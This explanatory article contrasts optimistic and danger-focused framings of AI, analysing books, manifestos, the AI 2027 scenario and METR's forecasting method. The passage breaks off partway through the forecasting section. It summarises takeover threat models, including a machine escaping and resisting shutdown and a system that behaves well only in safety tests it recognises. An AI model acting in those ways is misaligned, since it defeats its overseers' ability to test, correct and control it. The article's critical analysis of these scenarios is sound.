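# Techno-optimist and danger-focused framings of digital technology, and their effect on public discussion of AI

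## What are the two framings, and how do they differ?

Public discussion of digital technology, and of artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, draws on two broad framings. Techno-optimist framing centres on a technology's benefits and presents its risks as manageable, or as smaller than the harm from delay. Danger-focused framing centres on the harm the technology may do, now or later. The disagreement predates chatbots. In *The New Digital Age* (2013), a book about how growing connectivity would change politics and daily life, the Google executives Eric Schmidt and Jared Cohen dismissed the danger-focused account, writing, "Forget all the talk about machines taking over." They added, "What happens in the future is up to us."

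In that line, Schmidt and Cohen shift the reader's attention from what machines might do to what people will choose, without making an argument about machines. Their book, *The New Digital Age*, is more mixed than the line suggests. Kirkus Reviews found its optimism sometimes excessive and its chapter on terrorism "especially chilling". Optimists and pessimists can both discuss benefits and dangers, but their framings differ in which they emphasize.

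### What a frame does

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations and leaves others out. In the standard account, *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman wrote that a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though many texts do only some of these. His example was American news during the cold war, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the moral judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy.

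Coverage of AI fits this scheme. Frost and Carter (2020), in *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications*, coded 136 news articles, press releases and blog posts about AI tools that screen for or diagnose disease. In the most common frame, disease was the problem, slow and subjective human practice was the cause, AI was judged good, or at least inevitable, and the remedy was the AI tool the article was about. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the problem is a machine far more capable than people, the cause is the race to build one, the judgement is that building it is reckless, and the remedy is to stop. The two sides often talk past each other partly because optimists see AI as the remedy and pessimists see it as the problem.

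Entman stressed that omissions can guide an audience as much as inclusions. In the medical sample, 135 of the 136 items mentioned benefits and nine mentioned ethical, legal or social implications. Even if every statement in those items was true, readers could have come away with a lopsided picture.

*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes two ways researchers use the word "framing". The first, equivalence framing, means describing the same fact in different words. In the best-known experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. Another group read the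 same choice in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Support for the certain option fell to 22%, although the expected toll is 400 deaths under every option.

Emphasis framing changes which considerations an audience weighs most. People tend to support more spending on the poor when a question presents it as a chance for them to get ahead, and to oppose it when presented as a tax rise. Both descriptions can be true, but they describe different effects of the spending.

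Most argument over AI is emphasis framing, which draws attention to different considerations, rather than equivalence framing, which puts the same fact in different words. An essay on curing disease and an essay on losing control of machines have different contents. A pollster who told half a sample about a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other half about a 90% chance of avoiding one would be testing equivalence framing. The difference matters for judging the audience. People who change their answer because the same fact was reworded have made a mistake, but those who change it after thinking about a new consideration may be behaving sensibly. Druckman concludes that citizens mostly use frames competently. So a shift in opinion after a takeover warning is not, by itself, evidence that the warning fooled anyone.

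Names are a borderline case, because a new name can also add a new claim. In September 2026 President Trump urged the UN General Assembly to call frontier AI "super intelligence" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). "Superintelligence" usually means AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, so the new label adds a claim about capability. Sinha thinks that panic over rogue machine minds and utopian hype both depend on broken metaphors of this sort. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" was itself a marketing term from its first use, in a 1950s grant proposal whose writers needed one label for several unrelated problems.

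### How emphasis can reverse an attitude

A simple formula shows why emphasis can matter even when nobody learns anything new. Arendt, Forrai and Mestas (2022), in *News Framing and Preference-Based Reinforcement*, use it in a study of pandemic news in Austria. An attitude is the sum of a person's beliefs, each multiplied by the weight the person gives it:

attitude = (belief 1 × weight 1) + (belief 2 × weight 2) + …

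"Belief" here means a score for how good or bad the believed thing is. A framing effect occurs when a message changes how much weight someone gives each belief. In an invented example, someone scores beliefs about AI from −5 to +5, and gives +4 to its benefits, −3 to lost jobs and −5 to the possibility that AI takes over.

| Belief | Score | Weight before | Product | Weight after | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
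| Benefits | +4 | 0.6 | +2.4 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| Lost jobs | −3 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| AI takeover | −5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| **Attitude** | | | **+1.0** | | **−0.8** |

The beliefs are the same in both cases, but the attitude reverses. With the weight on jobs held at 0.3, the attitude turns negative once the weight on takeover passes about 0.21. At the original weights, changing the belief about takeover could not reverse the attitude, because the takeover score would have to fall to −15 just to bring the attitude down to zero, and the scale stops at −5. When a person already thinks an outcome is terrible but seldom thinks about it, a campaigner can shift their attitude far more by raising the outcome's weight than by making it sound worse.

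The formula also clarifies a dispute about present harms, meaning the damage AI already does, such as bias, misinformation, lost jobs or harm to children. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk lowers concern about these harms. In the table, the extra weight on takeover came from benefits, and the weight on jobs did not change. If it came from jobs instead, the weights would be 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and the attitude would be +0.6, so the person would still be favourable to AI but would care much less about unemployment. Both versions assume that the weights must add up to one, but Arendt and colleagues do not require this. Without that rule, a person can start worrying about takeover and still worry about jobs as much as before. Researchers can only find out which of these happens by measuring it.

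People also do not automatically adopt the frame of a text. Arendt and colleagues compared "alarmist" and "reassuring" commentaries on COVID-19 from two Austrian television channels. The commentaries moved viewers in the direction of the frame only when viewers picked the programme themselves, not when the experimenters picked it for them. In terms of the formula, a frame may often add weight to considerations that its audience already weighs heavily.

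Two further terms distinguish an attitude from its political consequences. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important, though Entman uses the word for how noticeable a piece of information is to an audience. Mobilisation means turning concern into action, such as signing a petition or writing to a representative. A person who scores −0.8 on AI may still rank it twentieth among the country's problems and never write to a representative about it.

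### Two distinctions, four combinations

Whether an account is hopeful or fearful is a separate question from what kind of support it has. The familiar contrast between sober forecasts about useful products and stories about robot revolt confuses the two. A near-term extrapolation extends a measured trend or an existing product a few years ahead. A scenario describes a sequence of events that has not happened and argues that it could. In a takeover scenario, AI systems escape human control and gain decisive power. The fear behind most takeover scenarios is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Some writers, including the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) in *VET*, use the term only for extinction, which leaves out futures where people survive without any say in what happens.

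Each combination of outlook and support has its own examples.

| | Rests mainly on a trend | Rests mainly on a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| **Hopeful** | *The New Digital Age*: connectivity and data keep spreading, and people make better choices | "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei: powerful AI squeezes a century of progress into a few years |
| **Fearful** | The argument from jobs: hiring of junior programmers has slowed as firms adopt AI coding tools, and other office work will follow | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: a superintelligent system forms goals of its own and defeats humanity |

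The scenario column shows most clearly how little outlook and support have to do with each other, because its two entries have the same origin. *AI as Social Technology* (Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) traces today's debate to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In 1993 Vinge described a "Singularity" in which AI would pass rapidly from human-level to superhuman intelligence. Then either out-of-control machines would casually eliminate humanity, or humans would become like gods with superhuman servants.

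In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reach a similar result with a different chart. It plots how seriously people take AI's transformative potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and organisational inertia. Many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics fall in the same quadrant because they take the potential seriously but ignore the bottlenecks. Both groups expect an all-powerful technology, but these critics want to slow it down.

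A "scenario" is not necessarily fiction. *Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) distinguishes stories about humanlike or superhuman AI from stories about existing, narrower systems, and finds both kinds in novels and films as well as in news and policy documents. Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* (2022), for instance, is fiction about voice assistants and surveillance. The boundary between the two kinds has since shifted. In 2024 the paper could describe every existing system as specialised in one domain, but a single general-purpose model now writes software and proves theorems.

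According to the normal-technology view, AI is transformative but will change society only as fast as people and institutions adopt it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who named the view, contrasted it with both "utopian and dystopian visions" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They offered it as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. As a prediction, it belongs in the trend column, slightly to the hopeful side of the middle, because it extrapolates over decades from the slow spread of earlier technologies such as electricity. They are wary of forecasting social effects over shorter periods, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they call the social impacts three to five years out "anyone's guess", even if AI's capabilities stay where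 they are.

Calling AI "normal" is also a framing. The education-technology critic Audrey Watters (2026) treats the word as a rhetorical choice in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who introduced the label, nearly agree. They write that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the better title, but they kept "normal" to signal an alternative to the belief that AI is exceptional.

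### A growth curve that argues for danger

The grid is harder to apply when someone uses a measured trend to argue for catastrophe. Schmidt does this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), twelve years after telling readers to forget about machines taking over. The paper names three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. As evidence, it cites exponential growth over decades in the computing power used for AI models, and investment in AI training that has doubled every year for nearly a decade (nine doublings would be a 512-fold increase).

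These curves measure the chips and money that go into AI. To conclude from them that AI will lead to a loss of control, a reader has to accept that more computing power will keep producing more capable systems, that some of those systems will act against their operators' wishes, and that the safeguards will fail. The first premise is an ordinary extrapolation that anyone can check against the next generation of models. The other two need separate evidence, because growth in investment doesn't show how systems will behave or whether safeguards will hold.

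One way to sort such cases is to ask what would make the forecast fail. If a flattening curve would be enough, the forecast rests on the trend. If the forecast could fail even while the curve continued for years, it partly depends on a scenario. By this test, *Superintelligence Strategy* does not fit cleanly into either column, and neither do many hopeful forecasts. One might predict faster drug discovery by extending a trend, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that a rapid cure for nearly all diseases also requires faster clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. The two columns are ends of a scale, and it is safer to place each step of an argument on it than to place a whole book. This is a reason not to call every benefit forecast grounded and every takeover warning speculative.

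### Morris's typology

Morris maps the same debate with the VET scheme, which classifies beliefs about AI by valence (how positive or negative the attitude is), effectiveness (how well AI works) and trajectory (how fast its technical progress, adoption and impact will be). The scheme yields four narratives. "Hype" is a positive view of powerful AI arriving soon, and "Doom" is a negative view of equally powerful AI. "Denial" is also a negative view, but of AI as weak and slow to improve. "Normalcy" is a neutral to positive view of AI as moderately effective and changing slowly.

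Valence is another name for the distinction between hopeful and fearful views. The scheme doesn't classify views by the support behind them, so Morris cites both Hendrycks and colleagues' argument about growth and security and Yudkowsky and Soares's thought experiments under "Doom". Anyone who wants to know how accurate such forecasts have been needs to distinguish between these two kinds of argument.

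VET captures disagreement about whether AI works, which the four-way grid misses. Bender, whose work Morris files under "Denial", doubts that "AI" names a coherent set of technologies, while Hendrycks and colleagues are preparing for machines that surpass people in nearly every domain. Both are fearful, but they share almost nothing else. The evidence on effectiveness is against "Denial". Morris cites long-standing mathematical problems that AI has solved and serious security flaws that it found and human experts had missed. Morris also sees an apparent conflict between complaining that AI is ineffective and complaining that society is adopting it too fast. This criticism is weaker, because an employer can buy a hiring tool that works badly, and the applicants it wrongly rejects are worse off even if another AI system is good at mathematics.

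## How does each framing make its case?

Schmidt and Cohen's *The New Digital Age* came out in 2013, as did *Our Final Invention*, a warning about superintelligent AI by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. Both books are written for general readers and describe machines that did not yet exist. Schmidt and Cohen make most of the future sound manageable, while Barrat makes it sound lethal. Later writers on both sides use many of the same methods.

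### Pinching shoes and cyberterrorists

Schmidt and Cohen write largely in the future tense. In their conclusion, which Blackman (2013) quotes, computers and humans "will increasingly split duties according to what each does well". They assign memory, speed and prediction to computers, and judgement and intuition to people. Software will help to catch terrorists, they write, and people will decide how to treat them under human laws. The reviewer for the Los Angeles Review of Books found the constant "will" hypnotic and began stressing the word without meaning to. The repeated "will" also hides differences in confidence. Schmidt and Cohen use it both for a reasonable prediction in 2013, that a man in his forties will have a complete record of his life online, and for a guess that haircuts "will finally be automated and machine-precise".

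Schmidt and Cohen also place household gadgets beside serious dangers. They predict shoes that pinch a wearer who is running late, a smell of coffee that replaces the alarm clock, and a hologram machine that takes a bored owner to the Rio carnival. They also describe hackers steering airliners onto collision courses and disabling heat monitors at nuclear plants. Hilbert (2013), in *Eric Schmidt and Jared Cohen, The New Digital Age*, thought this section could inspire cyberterrorists. Schmidt and Cohen's general rule about such dangers is that "for every negative, there will be a counterresponse" that could be a substantial positive. No event could disprove this rule, because it sets no date for the counterresponse and requires only that it have the potential to be positive.

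In The New Republic's *Future Shlock*, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov argues that such books are meant "not to predict but to reassure". On this reading, describing dangers helps to reassure readers, because they need trusted guardians only if there is something to guard against. Morozov also says the book makes its predictions by taking a familiar fact of world politics, adding the word "virtual" and speculating. For example, Schmidt and Cohen imagine Chechen rebels campaigning from Mongolia's internet until Russian pressure forces Mongolia to censor it. But the rebels had already kept their websites on foreign servers for more than a decade, eventually in Scandinavia, and the Swedes and Finns had not lost their freedoms.

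Morozov's complaint about evidence is stronger than the charge about motive. If cheerful and worrying passages both count as reassurance, no passage could count against the charge. Hilbert points to a passage that should count against it, in which Schmidt and Cohen warn that a fully integrated surveillance system would be "simply too powerful for anyone to handle responsibly" and name stronger legal institutions and an active civil society as the only remedies. This is hard to read as two Google executives telling the public that the right people are in charge. The *Christian Science Monitor*'s reviewer, though irritated by their faith in the internet's power to spread democracy, also refused to dismiss the book as cyber-utopian.

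Schmidt and Cohen hold users and governments responsible for what goes wrong. In a passage that the Council on Foreign Relations quoted when announcing their book, they write that the use of communication technologies for good or ill "depends solely on people". They expect readers to fight for privacy and avoid writing down anything that would look bad in court. Hilbert noticed that the book gives far less attention to companies that might shut people out than to governments that do. It has a whole section on governments erasing a minority's content from the internet, but only a passing remark about Chile on net neutrality, the rule that network operators must treat all traffic alike.

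The best reply to Schmidt and Cohen disputes their claim that technology is neutral. The Los Angeles Review of Books' reviewer argued that designers make some uses easier than others. For example, the internet's address system is a top-down hierarchy, which gives whoever runs it a means of control. If the reviewer is right, the companies that design such systems share responsibility for how people use them.

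### The Busy Child

Barrat's *Our Final Invention* opens with a story, told in the present tense, about a supercomputer that is rewriting its own program. Its makers, who call it the Busy Child, have disconnected it from the internet as a precaution. Each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3% more intelligent, and within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human.

The arithmetic works, since growing a thousandfold at 3% per rewrite takes about 234 rewrites, or one every twelve minutes for two days. But the result depends on the gain never shrinking. If each gain were 1% smaller than the last (3%, then 2.97%, then 2.94%), the machine would level off at about twenty times its starting ability, however long it ran. Barrat gives no reason in the story to expect one pattern over the other, which is the weakest point in the argument.

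The next step in the argument does not depend on speed. A capable system can achieve whatever goal programmers give it more reliably if it has more resources, more ability and no risk of being switched off. Barrat concludes that such a system will try to escape, and that it could destroy people without hating them, much as farmers plough up the dens of field mice. The argument depends on the claim that a capable system must pursue its goal without limit. It would not apply to a system that stops when a task is finished, or that accepts being switched off as part of the task.

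Barrat tells readers not to imagine human motives in machines, but persuades them partly by inviting them to do so, asking them to imagine waking in a prison guarded by mice and planning a way out. Some of the numbers are also there mainly for effect. Barrat has microscopic self-copying machines double every minute and a half and reach 68 billion in ten hours. At that rate they would pass 68 billion in 54 minutes, and the ten-hour figure fits a doubling time of about 17 minutes. The error makes the disaster slower than the premise implies, so it doesn't help Barrat's case, but a reader caught up in the story is unlikely to notice it.

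Barrat also uses biography in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a chapter that appeared separately online. It follows a trip to Virginia to meet friends of I. J. Good, the statistician who proposed the "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and moves between his theory and his work breaking German codes alongside Alan Turing. The chapter is strongest when it shows how selectively writers quote Good. They often repeat his line that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, but leave out the condition that follows, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell us how to control it. They also omit the paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Optimists and pessimists can therefore both quote Good accurately by choosing different passages, though he eventually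 came to see superintelligence as a threat.

Barrat blames AI's makers and the people who should have questioned them. He writes in *Our Final Invention* that experts who never question AI's safety are "suffering from delusions" and that the failure to watch for the threat is "almost society-wide". He says readers should start preparing and join the conversation, but offers them little else to do. A reviewer in Scientific American counted about half a chapter on solutions. The reviewer, who knew Barrat and advised an AI-risk institute without pay, reported that most AI researchers at the time dismissed the idea of a takeover, but argued that even a small chance of one deserved attention because the stakes were so high.

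### Counting the cost of delay

Ten years later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen reversed that argument about stakes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that AI could prevent many common kinds of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so anyone who slows it down is responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. He calls such deaths "a form of murder".

Delaying AI does harm, and a warning that leaves this out is incomplete, but Andreessen counts only the harm from delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then lead to 10 million deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, the delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by an eighth of a percentage point (8 billion × 0.00125 = 10 million). Whether someone should favour the delay therefore depends on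 whether they think a year of safety work would reduce the risk by more than that. Andreessen never estimates the reduction, and Barrat never estimates the harm caution would do.

Andreessen's manifesto reads like a creed. It opens with sections called "Lies" and "Truth", and Fortune (2023) counted 113 uses of "We believe". Instead of citations, it has a list of "patron saints", from Adam Smith to anonymous social-media accounts. Some of its statements are checkable economic claims, such as the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create. Others are hopes, such as a population of 50 billion. Andreessen presents both in the same form and with the same confidence. Fortune's writer also noted that he describes an economy that "spirals continuously upward" without mentioning centuries of market crashes.

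Andreessen blames a "demoralization campaign" that has supposedly run for six decades under names including "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "sustainability". This list groups people who fear an AI takeover with people who moderate online abuse, although the two often disagree about which problems matter. Andreessen urges readers to join his movement and build things, and calls the movement neither political nor utopian. Meyer (2023) rejected both claims in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. They are hard to defend, since the manifesto attacks central planning and regulation and promises near-free goods.

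The most effective reply to Andreessen came from another self-described techno-optimist. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Marcus, a founder of two AI companies, argues that optimism means finding risks and working on them, and that Andreessen treats the people doing this work as the enemy. The case against caution remains unproved even if, as Marcus grants, technology does great good. By Andreessen's own standard, someone who releases a dangerous system too early would also be responsible for the deaths it caused.

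### A forecast told as a story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) includes dates, a company and rivals, all of which Barrat's Busy Child story lacks. It follows a race, month by month, between two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind it, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging.

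The plot depends on a feedback loop in which OpenBrain uses its AI to do AI research, and the research produces a better AI that does the research faster. The group measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week with AI help improves methods as much as a week and a half without it.

| Date in the story | Leading system | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
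| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

The group also explains why Agent-4 turns against its makers. Training rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a few checkable areas the trainers cannot tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. Over time the system comes to value whatever scored well. It behaves well in safety tests, which it recognises because they are shorter and simpler than its ordinary work. In Barrat's version, dangerous drives follow from having any goal at all. The group's explanation improves on this because researchers can study today's training methods for signs of the problem.

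In October 2027, a joint committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The evidence against it is suggestive but inconclusive, and DeepCent is two months behind. The story splits here into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The split gives readers a decision to think about, but it makes the future appear to depend on one meeting with two options.

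The group says that the scenario aims for predictive accuracy and is not a recommendation. It also says that its evidence gets thinner after the end of 2026. Until then, the forecast mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, better methods and test scores. After that it depends on the feedback loop, and the group thinks events could plausibly unfold about five times more slowly or more quickly. *AI 2027* therefore begins as a near-term extrapolation and becomes a takeover scenario partway through. The warning about thinner evidence appears in an explanatory box, but the story continues in the same assured present tense, with the same precise figures for power use and approval ratings.

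The title caused a similar problem. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Their median estimates, the dates by which each thought there was a 50% chance that AGI would have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain this in a note that was originally a footnote and that the authors later moved to the foreword. Readers could believe that the group expected AGI in 2027 without misreading anything, because the story shows it arriving that year.

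*AI 2027* divides the blame among OpenBrain's leaders, the White House and Beijing, who each have reasons to keep going. The team behind the scenario invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company. At first the team asked readers only to argue with the scenario, and offered prizes for alternatives. Rodriguez and Cox describe its sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China verify each other's compliance with a ban on runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The team now recommends such a deal, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and its member Thomas Larsen wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The sequel uses a detailed story to make a hopeful outcome seem achievable, as *AI 2027* did for a frightening one.

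### Arguing for near-certainty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares present only one ending, disaster, and argue that it is easy to predict even though the exact route to it is hard to predict. They point out that nobody can trace each molecule of an ice cube in hot water, but everyone knows it will melt. Similarly, a novice can't predict a chess engine's moves but can predict that it will win. They can therefore tell a detailed takeover story about an AI named Sable without their argument depending on its details.

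Yudkowsky and Soares's central analogy compares training an AI to human evolution. Natural selection in effect trained humans to pass on their genes, and a taste for sugar helped because sweet food contained energy. Humans then invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste but supplies no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers similarly reward behaviour they like and get a system with preferences that only happened to produce that behaviour during training. Once the system is powerful enough to get what it prefers by other means, they argue, it has no use for people.

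The book's argument depends heavily on whether evolution is the right comparison. Developers can test a system and retrain it before building a stronger one, whereas evolution had no such step for correcting early humans' sweet tooth. Dog breeders, who do check their results, have produced mostly friendly animals. This is the best reply to the book, but *AI 2027* illustrates well that testing helps only if a system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. The dispute is therefore partly about evidence that researchers can collect, more than the book's title suggests.

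The claim that extinction is nearly certain is harder to defend than the claim that AI is dangerous. Suppose the prediction of extinction needs five premises, such as that developers will build superintelligence soon and that nobody will detect bad goals in time. If each is 90% likely given the others, the chance that all five hold is about 59% (0.9⁵). A 59% chance of extinction would still be more than enough reason to stop, so Yudkowsky and Soares could drop the prediction that everyone dies and keep their policy. Their title claims more than the policy requires, which makes it easier for critics to attack.

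Yudkowsky and Soares blame the companies racing to build superintelligence and the governments that let them. They want an international ban, with limits on large collections of AI chips and force as a last resort against a country that breaks the rules. They ask ordinary readers to contact their representatives and join lawful protests. They devote much less of the book to what people would lose under such a ban, including the medical advances at the centre of Andreessen's case, or to how long the ban would have to last.

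### Factories, hospitals and slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from history in *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and adoption as separate stages, with adoption usually the slowest. Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners rearranged whole buildings around smaller motors and retrained their workers.

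Narayanan and Kapoor also use a medical case to show why organisations are slow to adopt AI. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether doctors had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what they already suspected. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such caution to slow the adoption of AI wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

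Narayanan and Kapoor place responsibility on the organisations that deploy AI and the bodies that regulate them. They argue that a system can do serious damage only if someone gives it access and authority, which people can refuse, monitor or withdraw. They therefore want policymakers to build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb failures and attacks. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those developers. Unlike the other writers discussed here, they ask very little of ordinary readers. That suits an argument for patience, but leaves worried readers with little they can do.

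The most serious challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is the feedback loop in *AI 2027*. An AI company can use its systems for its own research without waiting for hospitals to buy them or factories to move their machines. If that research speeds up sharply, the company could have a far more capable system before the rest of society has adjusted to the last one. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that experiments still take time and computing power, and the AI Futures Project partly agrees. In *AI 2027*, hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times faster than a human, speed up progress only 50-fold because they have to wait for experiments. Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist but disagree about how much they slow progress. The history of electric motors cannot settle that disagreement, because motors did not help to design later motors.

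### Two authors who have used both framings

Schmidt's views changed in stages. In March 2016, an audience member asked him how to avoid all-controlling computers. His most convincing answer, according to Fortune (2016), was that they were too difficult to build, because AI still needed humans to define each problem and Google's Go-playing program had taken teams of people two years. That June, Schmidt (2016) wrote that "hypothetical, long-term concerns are far outweighed by our excitement". His co-author, Cohen, revised his views next. BIV's *‘We were really wrong’* (2018) reports that Cohen told a technology conference they had been mistaken to expect a clear division between human judgement and machine search.

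Schmidt then began to combine the two framings. In *You should be running toward AI*, a Masters of Scale podcast interview about his co-written book *The Age of AI*, he compared some AI systems to "nuclear weapons of a different kind" while urging companies to adopt the technology. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a policy on the nuclear comparison, which Barrat had used in 2013. They propose a counterpart to nuclear deterrence, in which each great power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. They also want governments to keep AI chips and models away from terrorists and to invest in their own chip production.

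Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write for officials, and they put states in charge of the future in place of the "us" of 2013. The public has little part in their plan. The strongest objection to the plan is that sabotage may not work. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage because China has already cut its main data centre off from outside networks. The scenario doesn't prove that sabotage would fail, but the plan depends on states being able to detect a rival's project in time and stop it.

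Amodei differs because he has held both views throughout. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he asks readers to imagine "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", then works through what it might do for disease, mental illness, poverty, democracy and work. He says there that he had mostly written about risks because they stood between humanity and a good future, but that people also need something to hope for. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he starts with the same imaginary country and asks how a national security adviser would react to its sudden appearance. The dangers he describes are AI systems with aims of their own, individuals who use AI to build weapons of mass destruction, governments or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment and unforeseen side effects.

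In terms of the attitude formula, Schmidt changed both his beliefs and their weights. He once thought an AI takeover was technically remote, but later helped plan for one. Amodei's belief about what AI could do stayed much the same, and he mainly changed the weights he asked readers to apply. Predicting what AI will be able to do does little to determine how a writer frames it. For example, the AI Futures Project borrows Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *AI 2027* to describe the month when most human researchers at OpenBrain stop being useful.

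Amodei spreads responsibility among AI companies, governments and society at large. He asks companies to study and disclose their systems' dangers, and asks legislators to begin with transparency rules and to keep advanced chips from authoritarian rivals. He rejects a halt to AI development because he thinks others would carry on. A reader persuaded by his list of dangers may wonder why his own company is building AI. His answer depends on the claim that a halt could not hold, which *Plan A* disputes. Optimists suspect that warnings advertise a product's power and invite rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. That is a reason to check an executive's claims against other evidence, including his promises about disease.

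### "Doomer" and "booster"

People on each side have a short name for the other. A "doomer" expects AI to end in disaster, and a "booster" promotes it and plays down its faults. Each label groups together people with very different views. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban and think disaster is nearly certain, but someone who puts the chance at 5% and wants better testing may also be called a "doomer". An objection to near-certainty doesn't refute the 5% estimate, though someone who uses one label for both may feel they have answered both. "Booster" likewise covers Andreessen, who treats caution as an enemy, and Marcus, who wants more caution.

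The labels also turn a dispute about AI into one about character. Barrat attributes experts' lack of concern to delusion, and Andreessen says that people "captured" by fear of technology suffer from *ressentiment*, a mixture of resentment and rage. Neither diagnosis helps settle whether a machine would resist being switched off or how many people would die because of a delay. "Booster" hints at a financial interest, which is at least relevant to whether a reader should trust someone's account, though a claim can be true even if a venture capitalist profits from it.

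In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei tries to narrow "doomerism" to mean both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. This lets him warn about catastrophe without accepting the label, but it leaves him to decide whose warnings count as religious. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for their conclusion, and those reasons need an answer regardless of the tone in which they are written.

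Critics of techno-optimism spend effort avoiding being labeled as opponents of technology. At 404 Media, a critic of Andreessen's manifesto predicted that readers would call the writer a "decel" (someone who wants to decelerate technology) and professed to be "a big fan" of technology in the abstract. The critic argued that Andreessen was attacking a position that hardly anyone holds.

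## Which kind of forecast has been more accurate?

Forecasts that extend a measured trend have been the most accurate so far, but only about the quantities being measured. Forecasters of every outlook have been less accurate about how people, companies and governments would respond. Forecasts of an AI takeover can't yet be judged on their central claim, because no takeover has happened and most of their deadlines haven't passed.

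### How an extrapolation works

The best-known trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. That model might finish an hour-long task in minutes, but it would fail at half of such tasks.

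To find a horizon, METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. In an invented case with a horizon of four hours and k = 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Someone who wants 80% reliability would therefore give the same model a horizon of one hour instead of four.

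METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date and measures how long the horizon takes to double. A forecaster can extend the line with

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time)

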